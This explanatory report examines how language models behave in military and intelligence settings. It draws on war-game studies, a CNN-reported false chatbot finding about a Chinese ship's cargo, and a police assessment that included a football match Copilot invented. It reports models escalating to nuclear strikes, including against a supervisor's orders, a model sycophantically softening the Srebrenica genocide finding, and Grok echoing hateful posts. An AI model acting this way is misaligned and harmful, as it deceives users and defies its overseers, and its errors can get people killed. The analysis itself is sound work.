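One way round the problem is to leave out the countries' names and change only the setting. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of the same air war, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each, one model played six unnamed nations over 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall counted the strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. International humanitarian law forbids such strikes.

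| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The region made no significant difference to these figures, but it did matter for some strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power plants. Gemini chose 1.8 times as many of these in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. The choice of model clearly mattered more than the region, though with only ten simulations for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate regional bias.

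Stronger evidence comes from disaster response, where a model's answer can be checked against a photograph. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether overhead pictures showed damaged buildings. Some requests also included a sentence that named the place but mentioned no disaster.

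When given no place name, the models reported damage in 7.4 per cent of the pictures of intact buildings. Naming the actual place, which had been the site of a disaster, raised this to 12.6 per cent. Naming a place with no famous disaster instead lowered it to 2.5 per cent, but the models also detected less of the real damage, 54.5 per cent instead of 68.5. Adding a "before" picture, as human assessors usually do, roughly tripled the rise in false alarms from naming the place, although it should have helped.

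Models can guess where a picture was taken, so leaving out the place name did not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues tested models on 204 pictures of undamaged housing in 34 countries. When models with downloadable weights mistook a picture from a country at peace for one from a country with a recent war, they reported damage 19.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent when they mistook it for one from another country at peace. Ukraine accounted for 58 per cent of the mistaken guesses of a country with a recent war, and some of those pictures showed Canada. The link between guessed location and reported damage was weaker in proprietary models, the kind that the Pentagon mostly buys.

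This experiment did not involve assessing airstrikes, but an analyst doing so would ask a similar question about a similar kind of picture, and would normally say where it was taken. A model would then probably report too much destruction in famous war zones and too little in obscure ones. Instructing the model to rely only on the picture cut the effect of giving a place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but it also reduced the detection of real damage by 21.3 points, so it is not a good fix.

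A model may also describe the same act differently depending on who did it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested how models label violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon. For Nigeria, even two models adapted to African conflicts were up to 31.7 percentage points less likely to label an act as violence if the state committed it than if a non-state group did so in identical tactical circumstances. Analysts who used such labels to count attacks would undercount those by government forces.

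Differences in how a model treats countries can be hard to spot in a long answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asks models for legal analyses of paired scenarios with the countries swapped. In one pair, about the recruitment of child soldiers by Armenia or Azerbaijan, a Mistral model's two answers opened almost identically and diverged only later, so a reviewer who skimmed just the first paragraph of each would have missed the difference.

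### Escalation in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on whether models lean towards force. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each run, one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, and each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 to 60. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict the escalation. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human feedback, escalated the most.

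Those models date from 2023 or earlier. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that defied a supervisor's orders.

Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm was premature, because the earlier experiments had not tried to restrain the models. They repeated a simplified version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested some simple remedies. Lowering the temperature, the setting for randomness, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think through ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

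This is good evidence that careless set-up caused some of the escalation, but weaker evidence that the remedies would improve advice. The researchers tested one model, with ten runs for each remedy. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but not necessarily more cautious. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent advice in escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

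More elaborate games have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Claude escalated at least as far as tactical nuclear strikes in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

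GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole cause of the difference. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

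Language also affects these decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game, advising a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When their side was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate was 53 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

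Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than that of the question. The instruction to do all its internal analysis in English should have made no difference to an English prompt, but it raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

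### From games to real advice

Some of this aggression comes from how the games were designed. Half of the 30 actions in Drinkall's simulation were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged violence. Touchent told the models that the leadership "expects you to WIN" and presented the crisis as a board game, partly because several models refused when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. A model that destroys a fictional country to win a game may have understood the task correctly.

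A fixed list of answers also leaves out much of what a good adviser would say, such as "ask the allies first" or "find out whether the radar was working". When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. Those 14 arms control answers all proposed cooperation with conditions.

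Few of these studies compare models with people. Payne cites an exception by Lamparth and colleagues, who simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Without such a comparison, a rate of 20 per cent for nuclear threats is hard to interpret. Simulations in which models control both sides also can't predict how often a war would start, because staff officers in a real headquarters could reject a model's suggestions.

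Researchers can use the games to compare models under the same conditions and check whether their advice is stable. The models do badly on stability, and the games' lack of realism does not excuse this. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, the researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once cannot tell whether another run would have produced the opposite recommendation.

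### Agreement with the user

A model can also shift its answer toward the officer's own opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so training on ratings can teach a model to agree with its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

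*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) found that pressure from the user was the main trigger for models' failures on questions about conflicts. In one exchange, a user asked a model to remove "genocide" from the opening of a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre and to treat the matter as an open question among scholars, although two international courts have ruled that it was genocide. The model agreed, retitled the piece "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the legal finding to a later section as one perspective among others. This example is public writing about history, so it doesn't indicate how often a model would distort an intelligence assessment to suit a user.

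Intelligence agencies are familiar with this kind of bias in human analysts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The presidential commission that investigated found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but it described a working environment that did not encourage scepticism about the accepted view. Directive 203 now requires analysis to be independent of political considerations.

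Unlike a junior analyst, a model has no promotion to lose, but it can still be sycophantic because it can pick up the preferred answer from the wording of the question. "Confirm that the brigade is preparing to attack" reveals more about the answer the user wants than "What is the brigade doing?" A human analyst who shades a report usually shades it towards what the leadership wants, but a sycophantic model could use the same evidence to tell a hawkish officer that the brigade is about to attack and a sceptical one that it is on exercise. Each officer might treat the answer as a second opinion.

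### Two meanings of bias

The US government and human rights groups both object to biased AI but define bias differently. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the chief example of a dogma to keep out.

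The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on writing the principles into contracts. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, a category that covers much intelligence work. Within the Pentagon, however, Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum also treats ideological tuning as the fault that its "objectivity" benchmarks should detect.

The order responds to a real problem. One of its examples is a model that made factual errors by changing the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developers had tuned it for diversity. But the neutrality principle is about what developers intended, and most of the leanings described above were probably unintentional. Probably nobody told GPT-3.5 to report fewer deaths in Hebrew, for example. The truth-seeking principle would cover that case if an agency thought to test for it.

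Groups such as Human Rights Watch use "bias" to mean discrimination, which depends on who gets worse treatment, not on what the developer intended. The two definitions can conflict. If a developer retrained a model to stop it labelling messages in African American English as angry, a rights group would see this as removing a bias, while a critic of "woke AI" might see it as adding one. The dispute is easier to settle when the question has a right answer, as with whether the sender was a threat, than when a model is giving an opinion about a war.

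Grok is a useful test case because its worst failure was a fault by either definition. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people. Its maker, xAI (now SpaceXAI), apologised and blamed a change in the bot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to go along with hateful posts instead of refusing.

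Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to prevent this. In the same week, xAI and other companies won Pentagon contracts for AI agents. According to Drinkall, the contracts cover planning and targeting.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that officials at several federal agencies had questioned Grok's safety and reliability. They reportedly worried that it was too sycophantic and too easily swayed by faulty or biased data, both serious faults in a tool for sifting intelligence. Advocacy groups have petitioned against its use, but it was added to GenAI.mil that August.

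The July 2025 posts are weak evidence of how Grok responds to military users today, because they came from an older model with instructions written for a social network, and the Pentagon's version presumably has different instructions. The posts are much better evidence that a few lines of hidden instructions can quickly change the political slant of a model's output. A buyer who tests a model once, without seeing its instructions or learning when they change, could miss a similar failure.

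## How a false answer becomes an intelligence report

Most of the errors described so far occurred in tests, where nobody acted on them. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that relied on a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so nearly everything the public knows about it comes from those four people.

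### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. In that account, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for US special forces in Asia and the Pacific, queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (drawn from intercepted communications) and produced a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.

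Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The boarding did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

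The remark about a war is one person's estimate of the risk. Analysts can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot, and in 1993 US intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, since China had agreed to the *Yinhe* search and the United States was not at war with Iran.

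### The checks that could have stopped it

The directives on analysis and sourcing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence may not have applied to this report. Special Operations Command Pacific is a military headquarters, and the sourcing directive covers only listed types of report and allows exceptions for time-sensitive operations. The directives are still a useful standard for judging the report, because they describe what a careful analyst would do at each step.

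The analyst could first have caught the error when the chatbot answered. To follow Directive 206, the analyst would have had to go back to the original sources, which were the manifest (or the report that described it) and the intercepted communications. The chatbot had only text to work from, so any real evidence of a nuclear component had to be in a passage the analyst could look for. If the analyst had looked and found none, the claim would have gone no further.

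If the analyst had found a passage about suspicious equipment, Directive 203's standard on considering alternative explanations would have applied. Many parts for a nuclear programme also have ordinary uses. Frequency converters, for example, control the speed of electric motors, which can drive centrifuges that enrich uranium or machines in a textile factory. A specialist would want to know a converter's specifications and buyer before calling it a nuclear component.

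The analyst should have checked further because the conclusion combined different sources. Public shipping data can be out of date or deliberately false, and an intercepted call can be vague, badly translated or about a different ship. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources. This means working out what each source contributed, which is easy to skip when a chatbot gives a single fluent conclusion. Had the analyst done this, they might have found that neither source supported the word "nuclear".

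The second chance came when AI turned the finding into a report. The analyst should have separated what the manifest listed from the judgement about what those items were for, and stated how likely that judgement was to be right. Reports on the case don't show whether the document did either. If the analyst asked the software only to put the finding in a standard format, not to check it, a faithful rewrite would have preserved the error.

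The 2024 standard on citing AI, 206-01, is the most relevant rule for this step. If the report had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, every reader would have known what to check first. But according to CNN, officials discovered AI's role in the report only when they investigated further. The report therefore probably didn't disclose it, or disclosed it where readers were likely to miss it.

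The third chance to catch the error came before the report went out, when a supervisor or another analyst could have compared it with its sources. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did. After that, it was up to readers to check the report, and they may have been poorly placed to do so. The report came from the Pacific command, but the ship was in the Middle East, where Central Command directs US forces. People in one command can't easily ask an analyst in another how a sentence came about, so they depend on the endnotes that Directive 206 requires.

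By the time aircraft took off, an operation depended on the report. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgements and to address the customer's needs. A commander about to board a Chinese ship needs to know above all how the report could be wrong. A sentence such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no specialist has confirmed the identification" would have been enough.

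Officials finally found the mistake through an ordinary check of the underlying intelligence. Supporters of rapid adoption could reasonably argue that human review did its job, but it did so very late, and nobody has explained what prompted it. If the check was a routine step before any boarding, it would probably work again, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report might get through. The case also can't show how often review succeeds, because a false report that reviewers miss may never be discovered.

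According to Schuler, CNN reported that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying what AI generates. 206-01 covers how to document the use of AI, but an analyst could record the version and the prompt perfectly and still pass on a false answer.

### What outsiders do not know

No one has named the chatbot. Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, notes that it could have been a commercial product or one the government built. It was probably not the version of ChatGPT or Grok on GenAI.mil, because it used classified intercepts and those versions are cleared only for unclassified material. They also arrived on GenAI.mil months later. Without the name, nobody outside the government can tell whether the mistake came from an old model, a current one or an unusual set-up, so the case is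 poor evidence about any particular product.

The ship's name and real cargo are also unknown. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story published by The Straits Times, adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going. The published accounts don't establish that it was heading for Iran, though readers may assume so because of the war.

Without knowing what the cargo was, it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot fabricated something or made a faulty inference. CNN wrote that it "inaccurately identified the material", which suggests that the sources mentioned a real material and the model took it for something else. That would be a faulty inference, like inferring explosives from a paper mill's order of sodium chlorate. "Entirely false" sounds more like fabrication, but the source who said it was describing the report, and one faulty inference about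 the cargo would be enough to make the report's main claim entirely false.

The chatbot may also have merged facts about two different ships, or the wording of the analyst's prompt may have steered it towards a nuclear answer. The prompt isn't public either.

Software that compares claims with the supplied documents might catch an invented component, but would probably miss a real item described as having the wrong purpose. Some accounts call the error a hallucination, but the published facts don't establish whether it was one.

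The basic story is worth taking seriously because it comes from several sources, it names the command responsible, and that command did not respond when CNN asked for comment. But some of the anonymous sources may want to slow the military's adoption of AI, and others may find it more comfortable to blame a chatbot than the analyst who trusted it or a supervisor who approved the report. Determining how much each was at fault would require the chat log, the intelligence report and the sources it drew on, all of which are presumably classified.

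### The senators' letter

Three Democratic senators demanded an investigation the day after CNN's story, in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Targeted News Service dates the letter 19 September and lists the signatories as Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for defence spending.

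The senators' letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine the aborted boarding and the US strike in Minab, Iran. On the strike, the senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated data. However, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) had reported that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The senators also asked whether there had been other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting, and wanted more of the eventual findings made public.

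They blamed policy as well as individual error. In their view, the Pentagon's AI strategy treats governance rules as obstacles to faster adoption. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in 2024 to govern the use of AI in national security. They accused the Pentagon of harassing an AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. The letter doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) had described that dispute in March, when Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies about their dealings with the Pentagon.

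The criticism of policy is plausible, but the ship case alone can't prove it. An analyst could have made the same mistake under the old memorandum, and nobody has shown that a deadline or an order from Hegseth led this analyst to skip a check. An inspector general could find out by asking what training the analyst had, who approved the report and whether anyone had waived a rule.

The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that target, just as none could promise reports without human errors. A more realistic rule would require a report to be checked against the original sources before anyone uses force based on it. The senators' letter points towards such a rule by emphasizing intelligence that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary.

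The letter also does little to independently confirm the incident. It attributes the ship case to "a public report", and IANS notes that the senators' material didn't independently establish the reported failures. Warner sits on a committee with access to classified material and may know more than he can say. No inspector general appears to have published findings on the case since the letter.

### A football match that never took place

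A British case from a few months earlier is better documented, because a parliamentary committee and a police inspectorate both investigated it. In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, which had rated the match high-risk. The police assessment's account of Maccabi's earlier matches included one against West Ham United in London that never took place. On the date in question, in November 2023, West Ham were playing the Greek club Olympiacos.

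The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI. He attributed the mistake to a search of social media and later to a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft supplies with its office software. He retired later that month, after the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in him.

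This was a fabrication, since there was no real match to misinterpret. Anyone could have found the error in about a minute by looking at a list of West Ham's results, without a security clearance or any knowledge of nuclear engineering. Nobody did so before the assessment went to the council group, which suggests that secrecy and technical difficulty were not the only reasons the ship report got through. Defense One (2026) describes research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results.

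The invented match probably had less influence than the chatbot's claim about the ship. The police relied mostly on violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and Dutch police disputed parts of the British account of it. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several inaccuracies in the force's evidence and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view. Without the invented match, the other errors would have remained, and the group might well have made the same decision. In the ship case, according to CNN's sources, the operation depended on the identification of the cargo.

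Confirmation bias may help explain why the false match went uncorrected. An officer who expects trouble from a group of fans has little reason to question one more item on a list of their matches. Something similar could have happened in spring 2026, when American analysts were looking for shipments that might help Iran, but no source has described what the analyst in that case expected to find.

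### Lost provenance

In both cases a claim became separated from its provenance, the record of where and how it originated. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but readers of the report apparently didn't. At West Midlands Police the record was so poor that the chief constable gave MPs two wrong explanations before he learned the right one, about three months after the council group's decision. He had the authority to question everyone involved, while an officer reading an intelligence report in another command has no comparable authority.

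A claim's source and uncertainty can disappear through a series of reasonable edits. Suppose a chatbot answers, "The item could be a centrifuge component, though the description is ambiguous." The analyst shortens this to "possible centrifuge component" in their notes. It becomes "suspected nuclear components" in the formatted report, and an officer briefing a commander calls the vessel "the ship with the nuclear parts". Nobody has lied, and each version is close to the one before it, but the commander hears the chatbot's guess as a fact and can't tell that a chatbot was involved.

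Reports from human sources lose their caveats in the same way, which is one reason the sourcing rules exist. An analyst can interview an informant again or reread a document on file, but a chatbot may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Unless the analyst saved the conversation, nobody may be able to reconstruct how the chatbot reached its conclusion.

### Borrowed authority

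An official format makes a claim look more reliable than it is. Schuler writes that the ship report's familiar format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers in the military learn to trust such documents because a report with a summary, stated judgements and the proper markings used to take a trained person hours to write, and often went through a reviewer. The format was therefore some evidence that somebody had done the work.

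A language model can produce the format of an intelligence report in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the content. If an analyst had pasted the raw chat into an email, readers would have asked obvious questions about it. After the second use of AI, which formatted the claim as a report, those questions seemed to have been answered already. In this respect the formatting was more harmful than a clumsy summary would have been, even if it didn't change any facts.

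The police assessment gained authority in a slightly different way. Members of the council group could not investigate foreign football fans themselves, so they had to rely on the police. When the police included an unverified match suggested by Copilot in their document, it became part of the official advice, and the group had no obvious reason to ask which items an officer had confirmed.

### Repetition that looks like corroboration

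Once a report circulates, other people cite it, and a single claim can appear to have several sources. A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one ship in 1,000 on a route carries nuclear components, and a report of such components is 20 times more likely for a guilty ship than for an innocent one. The odds start at 1 to 999. One report raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, which raises the probability to about 89 per cent.

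If the second and third reports only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 2 per cent. The three documents may look the same to a commander whether they are independent or repeat a single source. Without a record of where each report came from, the commander cannot tell a strong case from a very weak one.

Intelligence agencies made this mistake long before language models. Before the invasion of Iraq, American claims that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, whose invented statements reached US agencies in nearly a hundred reports. Chatbots make such repetition faster and harder to notice. If a false report enters a searchable archive, a model that answers from the archive can retrieve it and present it as evidence to the next analyst who asks. That analyst may think the system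 has confirmed the claim, when it has only found its own earlier mistake. There is no public evidence that this happened with the ship report, but also no public account of whether the military recalled every copy.

Details of the case also changed as news coverage spread. CNN reported that officials discovered the error in a report the analyst had put together. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. A newsletter passage reposted by Sommer (2026) called the planned boarding a "military strike". Brittiney V wrote that officials had found a hallucination, whereas CNN reported that they found the chatbot had inaccurately identified the material. The other versions all come from CNN's story, which relies on a few anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm it.

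## How errors reach decisions about whom to strike

In the ship case, officials found the mistake after military planes had taken off but before anyone used force. In targeting, an error that gets that far can kill people within minutes. Targeting also uses more kinds of software than report-writing does, and much of it isn't a language model. When a strike goes wrong and critics blame "AI", they may mean an image detector, a scoring system or a chatbot, and sometimes the error comes from an old database.

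### The kill chain step by step

The US military usually divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an intercepted call mentions a rocket launcher on a farm. Analysts who notice the call have found a possible target. They fix it by confirming what it is and where it stands, and a drone then tracks it in case it moves. In the target step, officers decide whether to strike and with which weapon. If they decide to strike, someone engages the launcher by firing on it, and analysts then assess the result from new pictures.

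| Step | Software that is not a language model | Possible work for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Object detectors, scoring systems | Translating calls, searching and summarising files |
| Fix | Mapping, phone location, sensor fusion | Matching names and places across reports |
| Track | Radar, video tracking | Little or none |
| Target | Target databases, weapon and fuel calculations | Summarising the file, ranking targets, drafting options |
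| Engage | Guidance systems in the weapon | None publicly known |
| Assess | Software that compares images | Describing images, drafting the damage report |

Translation and transcription programs are a borderline case. Modern ones generate text token by token, as a chatbot does, but their makers train them for one job. They can still add words that were not in the original or choose the wrong meaning.

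Maven covers several of these steps. According to Albergotti, staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and it can suggest and rank targets and calculate the fuel and munitions needed. Claude's document summaries went into the same program as satellite images and radar data, so an officer may not have known which line on the screen came from a language model.

The chain works differently for a fixed site, such as a naval base. Analysts locate it years before a war and add it to a target list. Central Command keeps the list for the Middle East, and military lawyers examine it. Albergotti reports that reviewers recheck each planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. An error in a planned target may therefore have been in a database for a decade before anyone acts on it.

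An early error can go uncorrected even if every later step works. If a mistranslation makes a shopkeeper look like an arms dealer, analysts can still correctly locate his house, a drone can follow the right car, and the missile can hit exactly where the crew aimed it.

### How errors combine

If each of six steps is right 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all six are right is

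0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

For the whole chain to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.1 per cent of the time.

The 90 per cent is an illustration, since no military has published such figures. The 53 per cent is not a forecast of how many strikes hit the right target, because some mistakes are harmless, such as a misspelled street name, and, more importantly, later steps can correct earlier ones. A soldier who worked with Israeli targeting systems told the Associated Press (AP) that AI might flag a house whose owner is linked to Hamas but lives elsewhere, and that people must confirm who is inside before anyone strikes it.

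Suppose a final reviewer stops 80 per cent of the faulty cases and passes all the sound ones. Of every 100 cases, about 53 are sound and 47 faulty, so the reviewer approves the 53 and about 9 of the 47. Roughly 85 per cent of the approved targets are then sound, up from 53 per cent before the review, but about one in seven still has a fault somewhere in its file.

Errors in real chains are often correlated, because several steps rely on the same material. Correlation can raise the chance that a chain contains no error at all. If every step fails on the same 10 per cent of cases, the other 90 per cent are free of error. But correlation also makes repeated checks less effective. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of 1,000 wrong targets. If they judge independently, about 8 wrong targets get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all consult the same outdated record, they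 may all miss the same 200.

Rushed reviews also let more errors through. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the AP that up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, and that with AI the military approves hundreds a week. If haste made each of three independent reviewers miss half the wrong targets instead of a fifth, 125 of every 1,000 wrong targets would get through instead of 8. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argues more generally that AI magnifies old sources of error as well as creating new ones.

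### Misread material in Israeli targeting

The most specific public evidence of errors early in the chain comes from Israel. In an AP investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI at nearly 200 times the rate before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israeli intelligence uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Officers can then check the results against the military's own targeting systems.

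The full AP text describes two mistakes that an intelligence officer said he had caught. One involved an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying it didn't notice at first. The officer was there by chance, and the error could have put people who had only talked about payments on target lists.

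In the other case, the system misidentified a list of high-school students as potential militants. Several people's profiles had an attached spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which contained at least 1,000 names from an exam list in one part of Gaza. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in their files.

The word and the spreadsheet were both real, so neither mistake was a fabrication. Catching them required someone who could read Arabic and had time to open the original. The profiles list the time of each call and the names and numbers of the people on it, but listening to the audio or reading a translated transcript takes an extra step.

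The same officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The AP gives no count and doesn't identify the software, which could have been a specialised translation program rather than a general language model. Human translators also confuse words with two meanings, and there are no figures for how often they do so in this work.

Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech, could introduce a more dangerous error by making up words that no one said. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can do this, and that the invented text can include violent rhetoric. A fabricated threat in a transcript would look like strong evidence to everyone who later relied on it. The records that the AP reviewed show heavy Israeli use of transcription tools and OpenAI models but don't identify the specific ones, so there is no evidence that this has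 happened.

The Israeli military told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. It also said its analysts examine targets independently and AI tools make intelligence work "more accurate and more effective". The "payment" case weakens this defence because a reviewer initially missed the mistake, though it also supports it a little because a second person caught it. The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* reports that Microsoft later acknowledged supplying AI to the Israeli military for the war but denied that it had been used to harm people in Gaza.

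After a strike, even insiders may be unable to tell which step failed. In November 2023 an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a car in which Hoda Hijazi was fleeing with her mother and three daughters. Only Hijazi survived. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably picked out a house, that other intelligence could have placed a person there and that the car had then left. Faulty information could have flagged the wrong house, he said, or the crew could have hit the wrong car. A second source confirmed the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

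### Unit 8200's language models

Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations for translation and other tasks. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The project's self-described lead, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a lecture that existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused to let the unit run its model on an internal, offline system.

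Sources told the magazine that the main benefit would be quick answers to questions about specific people. Ori Goshen's company, AI21 Labs, had employees working on the project as reservists. Goshen gave the example of asking a chatbot whether two people had ever met, but conceded that such models often give answers that make no sense.

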